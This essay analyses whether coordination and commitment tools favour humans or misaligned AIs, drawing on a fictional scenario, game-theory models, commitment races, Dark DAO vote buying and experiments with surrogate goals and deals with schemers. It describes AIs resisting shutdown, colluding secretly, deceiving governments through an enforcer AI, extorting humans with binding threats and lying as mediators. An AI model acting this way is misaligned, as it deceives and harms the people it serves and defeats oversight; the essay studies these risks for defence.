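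The post's main argument is that AIs could talk to each other much faster and more precisely than they could talk to people. If a government offered one AI a reward for betraying another, the two AIs might hold many rounds of talks before the government next met with the first. During those talks, the second AI could discover the offer and make a better one. The post compares this to rival colonial powers that made deals with each other at a local tribe's expense.

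This argument assumes that humans cannot tell which AIs to trust. If humans had a tool that reliably showed an AI's goals, they could join the negotiations or build an AI to represent them there. A commenter raised a related objection, that AIs which partly share human values might naturally form a coalition around humanity. The misaligned AIs might then unite against it, much as countries with little else in common have allied in wartime. Coordination technology would then help the coalition that includes humans as well as the one opposing it.

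Matthew Barnett, who studies the economic effects of AI, accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate with each other much better than people do, but he argues that this ability will grow gradually. Current AIs cannot merge, and if they slowly become better at cooperating, people will be able to see power concentrating and respond before the harm is extreme. Barnett expects humans to hand control to AIs when AIs are only modestly better than people at coordinating, so humans would never face a perfectly united group of AIs while still in charge. He also expects AIs with different goals to rely on laws and trade, because these usually take fewer resources than war.

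This may not be very reassuring to someone who wants humans to keep their influence, since it assumes that humans hand over control early. A gradual improvement in ability can also have a sudden effect. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations of the prisoner's dilemma in which eight kinds of program competed and those that earned more became more common. They measured transparency on a scale from 0, where a program gets no information about its opponent's identity, to 1, where it can identify its opponent exactly. In one set of runs, each program cooperated only if it assigned at least an 80% probability to its opponent being of a kind it would cooperate with. At a transparency of 0.47, every stable outcome was mutual cheating, but at 0.48, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully.

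The model is simple, and its single sharp threshold depends on how the researchers handle an open question about the length of certain proofs. Still, the model weakens Barnett's argument that people would have time to respond. Someone monitoring the AIs' behaviour would see no cooperation before the threshold, even though the AIs were steadily learning more about each other. Monitoring what AIs can find out about one another might give an earlier warning.

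### A scenario with two deals between AIs

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a fictional scenario that describes in detail how such cooperation could work, including which tools the AIs would need and when. It changes some of the assumptions in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group.

In the story, an American company's most capable AI, Agent-4, is misaligned and expects its developers to shut it down. It secretly lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The leading Chinese AI, Deep-1, is supposed to study the stolen copy, but Deep-1 is also misaligned, and the two AIs agree to work together instead. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs form a joint organisation that operates throughout the Chinese company. Deep-1 becomes so much more capable that the company renames it Deep-2.

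The story compares this to a corporate merger, but the AIs keep their separate goals, so it is closer to an alliance than to the kind of merger Dai describes. Each would like to cooperate for as long as that is useful and then seize power alone. They stay together because neither is ever strong enough to do that, and because they share an enemy and depend on each other. They do not need a joint successor to keep cooperating.

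The American and Chinese companies shut Agent-4 down, but it has already sent copies of itself elsewhere, and it later persuades more than a dozen governments to use it. By December 2027 in the story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 control enough weapons to threaten enormous damage, although they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They propose a settlement to Elara-3, an American AI that really serves its developers. Deep-2 would get 50% of space and Agent-4 would get 25%. Elara-3 would manage the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies and decide what happens to Earth.

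Elara-3 is improving quickly and might soon be able to defeat the other two AIs, so mutual dependence cannot hold this settlement together. The three AIs therefore design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce two agreements. One is a public arms-control treaty that slows AI development. The other divides up space, and the AIs disclose it only to the highest levels of the American government. Other governments, including China's, sign the treaty without knowing about the second agreement.

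Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the AIs need almost a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. Until then, the treaty depends on cruder measures. Countries shut down about 90% of the computing capacity used for AI and cut the high-speed cables between many of the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new model. Inspectors visit data centres, and intelligence agencies look for hidden ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the servers confirm that nobody is training a model.

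In the story, these verification and commitment tools serve both humans and misaligned AIs. The American government had begun developing some of them because it was considering a joint pause with China. According to the scenario, the measures work only because people had invested in them beforehand. Better human tools therefore help prevent a war, but they also give Agent-4 and Deep-2 a reliable way to secure three-quarters of space.

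The governments mistakenly trust Consensus-1, an enforcer that they did not design and cannot understand. The AIs know what it will do because they built it. Most of the world's leaders think the treaty is much narrower than it is, and China's government later falls after its own AI betrays it. In this story, humans have tools for checking computers but none that reliably shows them an AI's goals.

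Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped develop the scenario, thought its events were "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although similar things often happen in the war games his group runs. The author chose a version in which the settlement holds partly because that version was easier to work out, and thinks the settlement could just as easily have collapsed into war.

### Why deals between AIs might fail

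A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project scenario found the settlement implausible. To get a good deal, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove to Elara-3 that they had the weapons they claimed, but they had been trying to keep those weapons secret. The reader also asked why so many governments would sign a treaty without knowing how anyone would enforce it. The problem of proving strength without revealing secrets resembles Japan's in 1904, when explaining its military strength would have made that strength less useful. A privacy tool that both sides trusted might solve this problem for the AIs.

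Gatlen, in a long response to *AI 2027*, gives a more general argument against such deals. The original story includes an agreement between Agent-5, a more advanced American AI, and a weaker Chinese AI to build a successor that combines their values. Gatlen thinks both would probably have good reasons to make a deal but sees several practical obstacles:

- The weaker AI may not be able to tell whether the stronger one is deceiving it about the successor. It might therefore demand more than the stronger AI is willing to give.
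- The AIs would have to know how to build a successor that reliably pursues any goal at all, which human researchers have not managed.
- Designing and checking the successor takes time. Meanwhile humans might become suspicious, or someone else might build a stronger AI.
- An AI's values may be so mixed up with the rest of its network that it cannot extract them. Gatlen puts the chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to do this accurately at about 90%, on intuition alone.

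Gatlen also considers a simpler contract, in which the AIs draw lots instead of fighting. If open conflict had a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving the Chinese AI in control, the lottery could give Agent-5 an 80% chance of survival and its rival a 20% chance. This would double each AI's chance of survival without combining their values. But the loser would have to let itself be deleted, and there is no stronger third party to force it to.

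These obstacles are serious for AIs acting on their own, but coordination technology is meant to remove several of them. A trusted auditor could help the weaker AI check the successor, and a commitment tool could make the loser of the draw accept the result. If Gatlen is right, misaligned AIs would start out divided and have a great deal to gain from the tools.

### How much depends on the AIs' starting point

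Misaligned AIs that can unite without help gain little from coordination tools. Those that need help could gain a lot, but until they get it they are divided, which makes them weaker opponents for humans. Someone who expects the AIs to be divided therefore has more reason to worry about the tools than someone who expects them to trust each other from the start, but less reason to worry about the AIs if nobody builds the tools.

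In the simple model of influence, as before, humans hold 60% of all resources and lose half of them to coordination problems. If the AIs also lose half of theirs, humans can use 30% of the total and the AIs 20%, so humans have 60% of the influence. A tool that cuts both sides' losses by 40% lets each side use 70% of what it has. The human share stays at 60% because both sides gain in the same proportion.

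The result is different if the tool works much better for AIs. Suppose it cuts their losses by 90%, from 50% to 5%, but cuts humans' losses by only 10%, from 50% to 45%, perhaps because it lets AIs merge and humans cannot. Humans can then use 33% of the total and the AIs 38%, which lowers the human share of influence to 46%. The table compares this with the case where the AIs were already united.

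| What the tool does | Human share if AIs start united (5% loss) | Human share if AIs start divided (50% loss) |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 44% | 60% |
| Cuts both sides' losses by 40% | 52% | 60% |
| Cuts AI losses by 90% and human losses by 10% | 45% | 46% |
| Cuts AI losses by 90% and human losses by 40% | 51% | 53% |

The tool that strongly favours AIs lowers the human share by about 14 percentage points if the AIs start out divided and raises it by about one point if they are already united. With these invented numbers, humans should want such a tool only if they are more than about 92% sure that the AIs are already united. In the winner-takes-most version of the model, the same tool cuts the human share from 69% to 43% when the AIs start out divided.

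Humans can protect themselves by improving their own cooperation at the same time. If the tool cuts the AIs' losses by 90%, humans keep at least half of the influence as long as their own losses fall by about 27%. But a tool that cuts both sides' losses by the same percentage can still hurt humans if the AIs were more divided to begin with. If the AIs had been losing 70% of their resources, for example, cutting both sides' losses by 40% would lower the human share of influence from 71% to 64%.

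Refusing to build the tools would preserve the human advantage only until the AIs could build their own. Very capable AIs might design a way to inspect each other's code without human help. Building physical tools without human help would be harder. Agent-4 and Deep-2 needed factories, new chips and inspectors in many countries, and they got these because human governments also wanted a treaty.

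## The case that commitment tools make threats and separate deals more effective

Misaligned AIs that already act as one don't need tools to agree with each other, but they still have to deal with people, who have little reason to trust what they say. A commitment tool would let them make credible threats, meaning threats that the target expects them to carry out even if doing so would harm the AIs. They could also use it to offer one human group a deal that leaves the others worse off. The simple model of influence leaves out both possibilities.

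The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a bargainer can gain power by giving up options. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä cites Schelling for the point that being able to bind oneself makes agreements more stable and threats more effective.

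*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* describes cryptographic commitment devices that people have already used to coordinate automated agents with significant sums of money at stake.

### A threat that works only if it is binding

Suppose humans hold 100 units of resources. A misaligned AI can destroy 40 of them but would lose 5 of its own in doing so, and it threatens to do this unless humans give it 30. If humans refuse, the AI would lose 5 units and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so it would rather back down. Humans who know this will refuse and keep all 100 units.

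Now suppose the AI has a commitment tool, such as a weapon that it can't switch off and that fires automatically unless 30 units arrive by a deadline. Humans will pay, because they end up with 70 units if they do and 60 if they refuse.

Humans can use commitment tools too. If they act before the AI sets up its weapon and visibly bind themselves never to pay, the AI would only lose 5 by making a binding threat, so it doesn't make one. But if both sides bind themselves without seeing what the other has done, the weapon fires and both lose.

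| Who has bound themselves | What happens | Humans end with | AI's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Humans refuse and the AI backs down | 100 | 0 |
| Only the AI | Humans pay | 70 | +30 |
| Humans, visibly and first | The AI makes no threat | 100 | 0 |
| Both, without seeing each other | Humans refuse and the weapon fires | 60 | −5 |

The AI can profit from a threat even if humans are not sure it would attack. Humans lose 30 if they pay and 40 if the AI attacks, so paying is better for them if they think the chance of an attack is above 75%. If they think the chance is only 50%, the AI can still get them to pay any amount below 20.

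The AI also has to convince humans that it will stop once they meet its demand. If it took 30 units and then demanded 30 more, humans who gave in twice would have 40 left, fewer than if they had refused at the start. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data after payment. A tool that makes promises credible can therefore make extortion more profitable.

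### Strategies that humans may be unable to copy

Threats are the seventh item on Christiano's list of ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Agents with 1% of the world's resources might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. If humans believe them, giving up half is better than losing everything. Taylor's theorem assumes a fixed prize, so its guarantee for the majority does not apply here.

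Copying this strategy would not help humans. If each of the 99 human groups in Christiano's example made the same threat, 100 parties would each demand half the world, and at most two could get it.

Reckless agents may be able to make commitments that cautious ones cannot. Humans have good reason to be cautious, because they want to keep their options open. A government would also find it hard to pledge to lose 40% of everything rather than pay a smaller ransom, because its successor could reverse the pledge. An AI with a fixed goal gives up less by binding itself early. So even if both sides have the same commitment tools, the AI may be more willing to use them.

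Humans could make their pledges more believable by handing decisions to machines, but matching an AI's threats this way might mean giving up some of the control they were trying to protect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate them to AI agents. Nobody could then correct a mistaken or disproportionate commitment, and in a network of agents one such commitment could trigger others.

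### The race to commit first

In the threat game, whoever visibly commits first gets the better outcome. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could lead agents to commit before they have thought carefully. The argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will usually give in to credible threats themselves, so each can gain by committing before the others do.

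In the threat game, each side can have good reason to gamble on committing, even though the weapon fires if both do. Suppose the AI has to decide whether to lock in its threat before it can see whether humans have bound themselves. It gains 30 units if they have not and loses 5 if they have, so locking in is the better gamble unless the AI is at least 86% sure that they have. Humans face a similar choice. If they bind themselves, they end up with 60 units if the AI has already locked in its threat, and 100 if it has not and sees their pledge in time. If they stay flexible, they expect to give in to the threat and keep 70. Binding themselves is the better gamble as long as they think there is less than a 75% chance that the AI has already locked in its threat.

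*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a version of this problem in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and only later find out that the other has done the same. The danger comes from the delay between making a commitment and verifying it, so a commitment tool that works instantly could make conflict more likely if the matching verification tool is slow.

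Even commitments intended to prevent bullying can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing unfair demands but define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

For example, suppose AIs A and B are dividing 100 units, and both get nothing if they fight. A can use all 100 units, but B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If A has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, their demands add up to about 117, and each sees the other as a bully it has promised to punish.

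Kokotajlo argues that even AIs clever enough to be dangerous might make such commitments, because each agent benefits individually from committing early, when it knows less, even though agents would benefit collectively from learning more first. Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that AIs may differ, since people can't summon lifelong resolve on a whim, while an AI might be able to do it by changing its code. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against than people are.

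Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, and nobody has shown that advanced AIs would behave this way. But there is no agreed solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed one, but within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. He or she still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

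A waiting period before commitments become binding might also help, because each side could withdraw a demand after seeing the other's. Both sides would have to accept the waiting period before either made a binding commitment.

### Buying off one member of a coalition

An AI that can make binding promises may not need to threaten anyone. Suppose three human blocs hold 30 units each and the AI holds 10. If all three resist the AI, each keeps its 30 units. If one leaves the coalition, the AI defeats the other two and takes all 60 of their units.

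The AI promises that the first bloc to leave will end up with 40 units. Without a commitment tool, this offer is worthless because the AI has no reason to honour it after winning. If the promise is binding, the bloc gains 10 units by leaving. The AI ends up with 60 units and the two loyal blocs with none, so the human total falls from 90 to 40.

The AI may not have to offer that much. A bloc that expects another to leave will get nothing by staying loyal, so it may accept far less than 30 to leave first. The secret agreement to divide up space in the AI Futures Project scenario is this kind of deal.

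The blocs can defend themselves with the same kind of tool. Suppose each deposits 11 units in escrow and forfeits them if it leaves. Leaving now gives a bloc 29 units, one fewer than staying. In general, the bond has to be larger than the extra amount that the AI offers, which is 10 in this case. Several other things also have to go right:

- The bond has to be large enough for the best offer the AI could make. A bond of 11 does not stop a bloc from accepting 45 units, and the AI could afford to pay that out of what it takes from the other two.
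- Someone has to notice the betrayal. If there is only a 50% chance of this, the bond has to be above 20 to deter a bloc from accepting 40.
- The escrow account has to be out of the AI's reach. A bloc that expects the AI to win and return its deposit has nothing to fear.
- Each bloc has to see that the others have posted their bonds. Otherwise it may expect one of them to leave, in which case leaving first for 29 units is better than staying and getting nothing.

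Humans therefore need both verification and commitment tools before the AI makes its offer. An AI that can keep the deal secret has a further advantage, because the other humans won't know whose bond to take.

### Contracts that buy votes

People have already built tools that use secret, enforceable payments to divide a group. The targets are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on how to spend shared funds. A DAO's rules run as programs on a blockchain, and members who hold more of its tokens usually have more votes. In November 2023, DAO treasuries held more than $17 billion in total.

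Buying votes is normally risky because the buyer may not be able to check how the seller voted, and the seller may not get paid. A smart contract, a program that holds money and pays it out automatically when certain conditions are met, can solve both problems. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) presented a working attack of this kind on the voting system CarbonVote.

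Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, built the first working prototype of a "Dark DAO", an organisation for buying votes. It pays members if and only if they vote as directed, and it keeps their participation confidential. The prototype runs on trusted hardware, which hides data even from the machine's operators. They also built a simpler version that is easier to use but less confidential.

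Austgen and colleagues proved, in a simplified model, that the risk of large-scale bribery rises as voting power becomes more dispersed. A briber may need to persuade only one or two people in an organisation with a few dominant voters, but has to buy many votes when power is spread widely. That used to require finding and trusting many strangers. A Dark DAO automates most of that work. In Coase's terms, it lowers the briber's costs of checking and enforcement.

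In the same model, changing someone's vote costs slightly more than twice what that person gains if their side wins, because they give up the gain and suffer an equal loss. If a decision is worth $3 to a voter, the briber has to pay a little over $6. Voters who care little about the result are cheap to bribe, even if the decision matters a lot to the group.

Austgen and colleagues did not think Dark DAOs were a threat at the time, because a few large token holders dominated many DAOs. But some platforms openly sell voting power. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* examines several of them, including LobbyFi and Event Horizon, and notes that buyers sometimes have altruistic aims.

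The prototype shows that secret, enforceable side payments are technically possible, but it depends on a program that can check each vote. It is much harder for a program to check that a government has stopped resisting an AI, or that a company has quietly switched off its monitoring. An AI that wanted to buy off a human bloc would need a reliable way to observe what the bloc did.

### Refusing to pay

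The most direct defence against threats is for humans to bind themselves first. In the threat game, they don't have to rule out paying entirely. If they pay with probability *p*, the AI gains 30*p* on average from payments and loses 5(1 − *p*) from carrying out its threats, so it makes a net loss when *p* is below 1/7.

A policy of refusing to give in to threats only works if the AI learns about it before committing. If the AI has already locked in its threat because it expected humans to give in, their refusal leads to the attack they were trying to prevent. The policy also has to cover everyone the AI might threaten. If two blocs adopt it and a third does not, the AI can threaten the third. Joint refusal is therefore another agreement that a human coalition has to reach and enforce, while a unified actor can decide on a threat without negotiating with anyone.

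Humans could also avoid learning whether a threat is binding. Leskelä argues that cooperative commitments may be easier to make than threats, because verifying a complicated commitment often takes some work from both sides. Two parties that want to trade will do that work, but the target of a threat may refuse. An AI that expects its target to refuse has less reason to bind itself.

Leskelä notes an exception for simple mechanisms, which a target may be able to understand without much help. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union apparently built a system that could launch nuclear retaliation based on sensor data with very little human involvement. Such a device can make a destructive threat credible, but it is too crude to enforce a detailed trade agreement. Simple commitment tools may therefore help with threats before anyone has good tools for making deals.

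Humans who monitor AIs for safety may also find it hard to avoid learning whether an AI's threat is real. A tool that reliably reveals an AI's goals and plans could confirm that the AI would carry out the threat, which would make giving in more tempting.

However, AIs may be too opaque at first to make complicated commitments that others can check. Leskelä suggests they might later redesign themselves to be more transparent. If so, humans would have some time to set up defences before AIs could make sophisticated, credible threats.

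### Making failed threats less destructive

Some researchers trying to reduce the damage when bargaining breaks down have suggested surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives their AI agent so that others will threaten something harmless. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

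*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, a business owner who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care just as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 but Bob's business is unharmed.

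In the threat game, humans could give their negotiating agent the goal of stopping the AI from wasting 5 units of its own resources. The agent would have to treat that waste as seriously as the loss of 40 human units. If the AI then made this harmless threat and the agent refused, humans would keep all 100 units instead of 60. But an agent that would have given in to the original threat would also give in to this one, and humans would still lose 30. Surrogate goals can therefore prevent destruction without reducing how much an AI can extort.

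Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They measured whether a model with the surrogate goal gave in to the money-burning threat as often as the original model gave in to the ordinary one. Simply explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) came closest to the desired behaviour.

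A method with three separate steps did almost as well. The model first checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrites the threat as the corresponding ordinary one, then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. That conversation doesn't include the fact that the real threat was harmless, so this fact can't influence the final decision.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. These results come from older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The experiment also did not test whether a rival would believe that an agent had the surrogate goal. The idea depends on that belief, because if Alice doubts the goal, she will threaten to run the adverts.

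Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni gives another example, in which parties agree to accept the result of a simulated war if their negotiations fail.

Suppose two AIs have each locked in a demand for 60 of 100 units. A war would destroy half the resources and give each AI a 50% chance of winning the rest, so each would get 25 units on average. If they instead simulated the war and gave the winner all 100 units, each would get 50 on average. Neither would have to lower its demand or agree with the other about what is fair. But both would have to trust the simulation, and the loser would have to accept the result, as with a lottery.

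Making conflict less damaging may also encourage parties to demand more. DiGiovanni suggests that a party may agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if it can verify that the other side's demands would have been the same without its participation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments people can verify afterwards, and show that even determining whether one exists is computationally hard in some settings.

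Early decisions could also rule these methods out. For example, developers might try to keep an AI under control by forbidding it to change its goals without human approval. DiGiovanni points out that this rule would stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify work to prevent such mistakes.

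### Offering deals to misaligned AIs

Humans can also use binding promises to divide the AI side. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI that is misaligned but has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The AI expects more capable AIs to replace it, and they may not share its goals. Humans could offer it resources in return for evidence of its misalignment, help with safety research, or information about security flaws. Both sides would gain if the deal stopped a later AI from taking over.

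Suppose there is a 40% chance that a later AI will take over, and a 5% chance that such an AI would share the early AI's goals. Without a deal, the early AI can expect 2% of the future and humans can expect 60%. If the early AI's help would cut the chance of a takeover to 20%, humans could promise it 5% of whatever they keep. Humans' expected share would then rise to 76%, and the early AI's would rise to 5% if it was sure they would keep their promise. The deal would still be worthwhile for the early AI if it thought humans were more than 25% likely to do so.

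Humans may struggle to make offers that AIs can trust. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that AIs are vulnerable when judging whether humans are telling the truth, because humans have so much control over them. Developers often test models in fictional situations, so a genuine offer could look like another test. A company also can't guarantee how future governments will treat an AI's property.

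Redwood Research suggests setting up a foundation whose trustees would represent the interests of AIs that accept deals. The foundation would hold the payment, mostly in escrow, until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The same kind of arrangement could hold a bond for a human bloc.

There is little evidence so far about how AIs would respond to such offers. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which researchers at Redwood Research and Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But offering money made no more difference than offering to pass Claude's objections on to Anthropic's model welfare lead.

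Paying AIs for evidence of past scheming could also backfire, because an AI might scheme and save the evidence to sell later. Transformer reports a proposal for developers to mark genuine offers with a tag they promise never to use dishonestly, and to compensate AIs they deceive in safety tests. Developers would have to give up some useful tests to keep that promise.

These deals depend on the early AI and its successors having different goals. If the early AI in the example were certain that a later AI would share its goals, it could expect 40% of the future without helping humans. To make helping worthwhile, humans would have to promise it more than 25% of what they kept, leaving themselves less than the 60% they could expect without a deal. Humans can therefore use binding promises to divide AIs with different goals, but they can't offer a unified actor anything that would make it work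 against itself.

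## The case that the effect depends on which tools are built and who runs them

Commitment tools include both the bond that holds a human coalition together and the weapon that makes an AI's threat believable, so it may not make sense to ask whether coordination technology as a whole favours humans. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Oly Sourbut, Lizka Vaintrob and Rose Hadshar take this view in Forethought's April 2026 article about the AI auditor, mediator and arbitrator. They accept that such tools could help bad actors as much as good ones, or more. Rather than speed up coordination technology in general, they want people to pick out "defense-favoured" versions, which do more to protect society than to help anyone exploit it.

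### Six tools and three ways to shift power

The article sketches six tools, starting with those that seem easiest to build:

- Fast facilitation, in which an AI interviews up to 300 people separately, summarises where they agree and disagree, and revises its proposals until they have broad support.
- Automated negotiation, in which each side's AI delegate bargains through a neutral mediator.
- Cheap arbitration by a neutral AI, which can also release money from escrow.
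- Background networking, in which AI helpers look for people who would gain from working together.
- Structured transparency, in which an AI compares an institution's internal records with its public claims and reports any mismatch to an oversight body.
- Confidential monitoring, the work of the jointly hired AI auditor.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) groups arbitration, structured transparency and confidential monitoring separately because they help people trust an agreement or an institution. The other tools mainly help people find an agreement.

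The April article gives three ways the tools could shift the balance of power. Some actors could get them earlier than others, some could get better versions, and the tools could remove a barrier that only some actors face. The case that they help divided humans more relies on the third way, since a unified AI doesn't face the barriers that keep rival states apart. But criminals face special barriers too. A price-fixing ring can't take a cheating member to court, so a private arbitrator may be more useful to it than to an honest business.

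Individuals and small groups could gain power relative to states and other institutions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader, and would then need no human supporters. Today the difficulty of organising a coup protects everyone else. But the April article notes that small cliques with clear interests can already act together more easily than large groups, so a tool that helps scattered people find each other might reduce the cliques' advantage.

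### Why Forethought would build them anyway

Forethought supports going ahead with coordination tools mainly because the benefits could be very large. Without better coordination, competition pushes AI developers to race even if all of them would prefer to be careful. The tools could also help the rest of society organise against people who misuse them.

The authors also think someone will almost certainly build the tools, so people who start early can influence which versions appear and how seriously their makers take the risks. This argument is more convincing for commercial products such as automated negotiation than for confidential monitoring, which the authors expect to need money from governments or philanthropists. Funding a monitoring tool might make it arrive much earlier than it otherwise would.

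Some uses also seem to carry little risk. The article's examples are open facilitation and "charter tech", which looks for loopholes in an organisation's rules, if everyone has access to it. Beyond these, the authors are not confident which versions are best and have seen no convincing analysis by others. They call the overall balance of harms and benefits an open question.

### What each side gains from each tool

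The dangers the article lists come mostly from people, such as companies that collude or groups that plot a coup. The table extends the article's approach to misaligned AIs, using the arguments from earlier sections, and adds physical inspection, which is not one of Forethought's six tools.

| Tool | What a human coalition gains | What a unified AI gains | What several divided AIs gain |
|---|---|---|---|
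| Open facilitation | Faster agreement that everyone can examine | Little, unless it runs the discussion | Little, because humans could read any plan they made |
| Confidential negotiation | Deals that depend on facts neither side will reveal | A private way to approach one human bloc | A way to find allies without alerting humans |
| Binding contracts | Bonds that deter members from leaving | Believable threats and side payments | A way to enforce a division of the gains, or a merger |
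| Confidential monitoring | Proof of compliance without giving away secrets | Little, unless it controls the monitor or wants to prove a threat is real | A way to check each other's code and reserves |
| Physical inspection | A count of chips and a search for hidden data centres | Almost nothing, and fewer places to hide | Some assurance, if humans inspect on their behalf |

Physical inspection seems to be the coordination tool that most favors humans. People control the buildings being inspected and can walk into them, while AIs would need robots or human inspectors, as Agent-4 and Deep-2 did in the AI Futures Project scenario.

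Confidential monitoring is harder to judge because it relies on records that a cheat can forge. When a reader raised this, a Forethought author replied that a good monitor would have to investigate actively, perhaps using robots with cameras. Faking surroundings that an investigator can explore is much harder than faking a set of files. The reader objected that many agreements depend on things no camera can show, such as whether a developer meant to evade a limit. The author accepted that such things are difficult to observe, but had mainly other uses in mind.

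Open facilitation also has drawbacks. Austgen and colleagues point out that votes in DAOs are usually public, and that members tend to vote with influential people to protect their own reputations. An AI facilitator can also alter the opinions it passes on. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a small Google model used to improve people's posts shifted their stance on every topic tested, making them more favourable on all topics except atheism. Models tended to push posts against atheism even though their own stated opinions of it were positive, so asking a facilitator for its views might not reveal its influence. Publishing the original posts beside the rewritten ones would at least let people compare them.

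### Secrecy and automatic enforcement

Binding contracts and confidential negotiation are most dangerous together. A harmful agreement usually fails because outsiders discover it or a member breaks it. Secrecy makes discovery less likely, and automatic enforcement penalizes members who break the agreement.

Suppose three companies fix prices, and each could make an extra $5 million by undercutting the others. They can't sue a cheat, because the agreement is illegal. But if each company deposits $6 million in a smart contract that pays the money to the other two when it detects a lower price, cheating no longer pays. If the contract were public, a regulator could read it and stop the scheme. If it is secret, the regulator may need one of the companies to confess. Regulators often encourage confessions by cancelling the fine of whoever confesses first, but the contract could take that company's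 deposit.

*Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* examines how companies could use these tools to collude. But Cong and He (2018) argue in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* that smart contracts can also help new firms enter a market, which benefits consumers. Firms that maintain a blockchain together still share information, however, and this may help them collude. Cong and He suggest separating the people who keep the records from those who use them. The effect therefore depends on who can see the information as well as how much of it is secret.

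Human coalitions can often manage with less secrecy than an AI that wants to divide them. Two governments that agree to pause AI development may need to hide what their data centres do, but they can publish the treaty, the size of the deposits and the name of the auditor. An AI that is buying off one of those governments needs to hide the deal itself. A contract system that kept data private but published the terms of every contract would therefore still be useful to the governments, but much less useful to the AI. Publishing the terms would not prevent threats, which also work in public, and it could expose a government that wanted to sound out a rival quietly.

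Forethought sees a similar problem with background networking. If the system shows what people want to too many others, companies and states can use it for surveillance. If it keeps everything private, criminals can use it to find each other. Forethought suggests filtering who can see what, but says it is not sure how best to do this.

### AI intermediaries as a weak point

A commenter on Forethought's article warned that if AIs did all the mediating, arbitrating, auditing and negotiating for people, a misaligned or hacked AI would have a powerful position inside human agreements.

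A mediator might know that developer A would accept a pause of up to nine months and that developer B wants at least six. An honest mediator would propose a pause of between six and nine months. A misaligned one could say that no deal is possible, and neither developer could easily tell that it was lying, because the tool works by hiding each developer's figure from the other. The misaligned mediator could also pass both figures to another AI.

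The simple model of influence shows roughly how much damage a misaligned intermediary could do. In the original example, a tool that cut both sides' coordination losses by 40% raised the human share of influence from 44% to 52%. If the intermediary diverted about 15% of the humans' usable resources to the AIs, the human share would fall back to 44%. If it diverted more, humans would be worse off than without the tool.

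Another reader argued that society could become more vulnerable even if AIs are no better than people at coordinating. A capable misaligned AI might easily work with the simpler, obedient AIs that handle people's contracts. Even if working with them were no easier than working with humans, it would have more ways to interfere than it has now. The reader compared this to digital banking, which probably gave hackers more to exploit, and thought it good that nuclear weapons rely on primitive computers.

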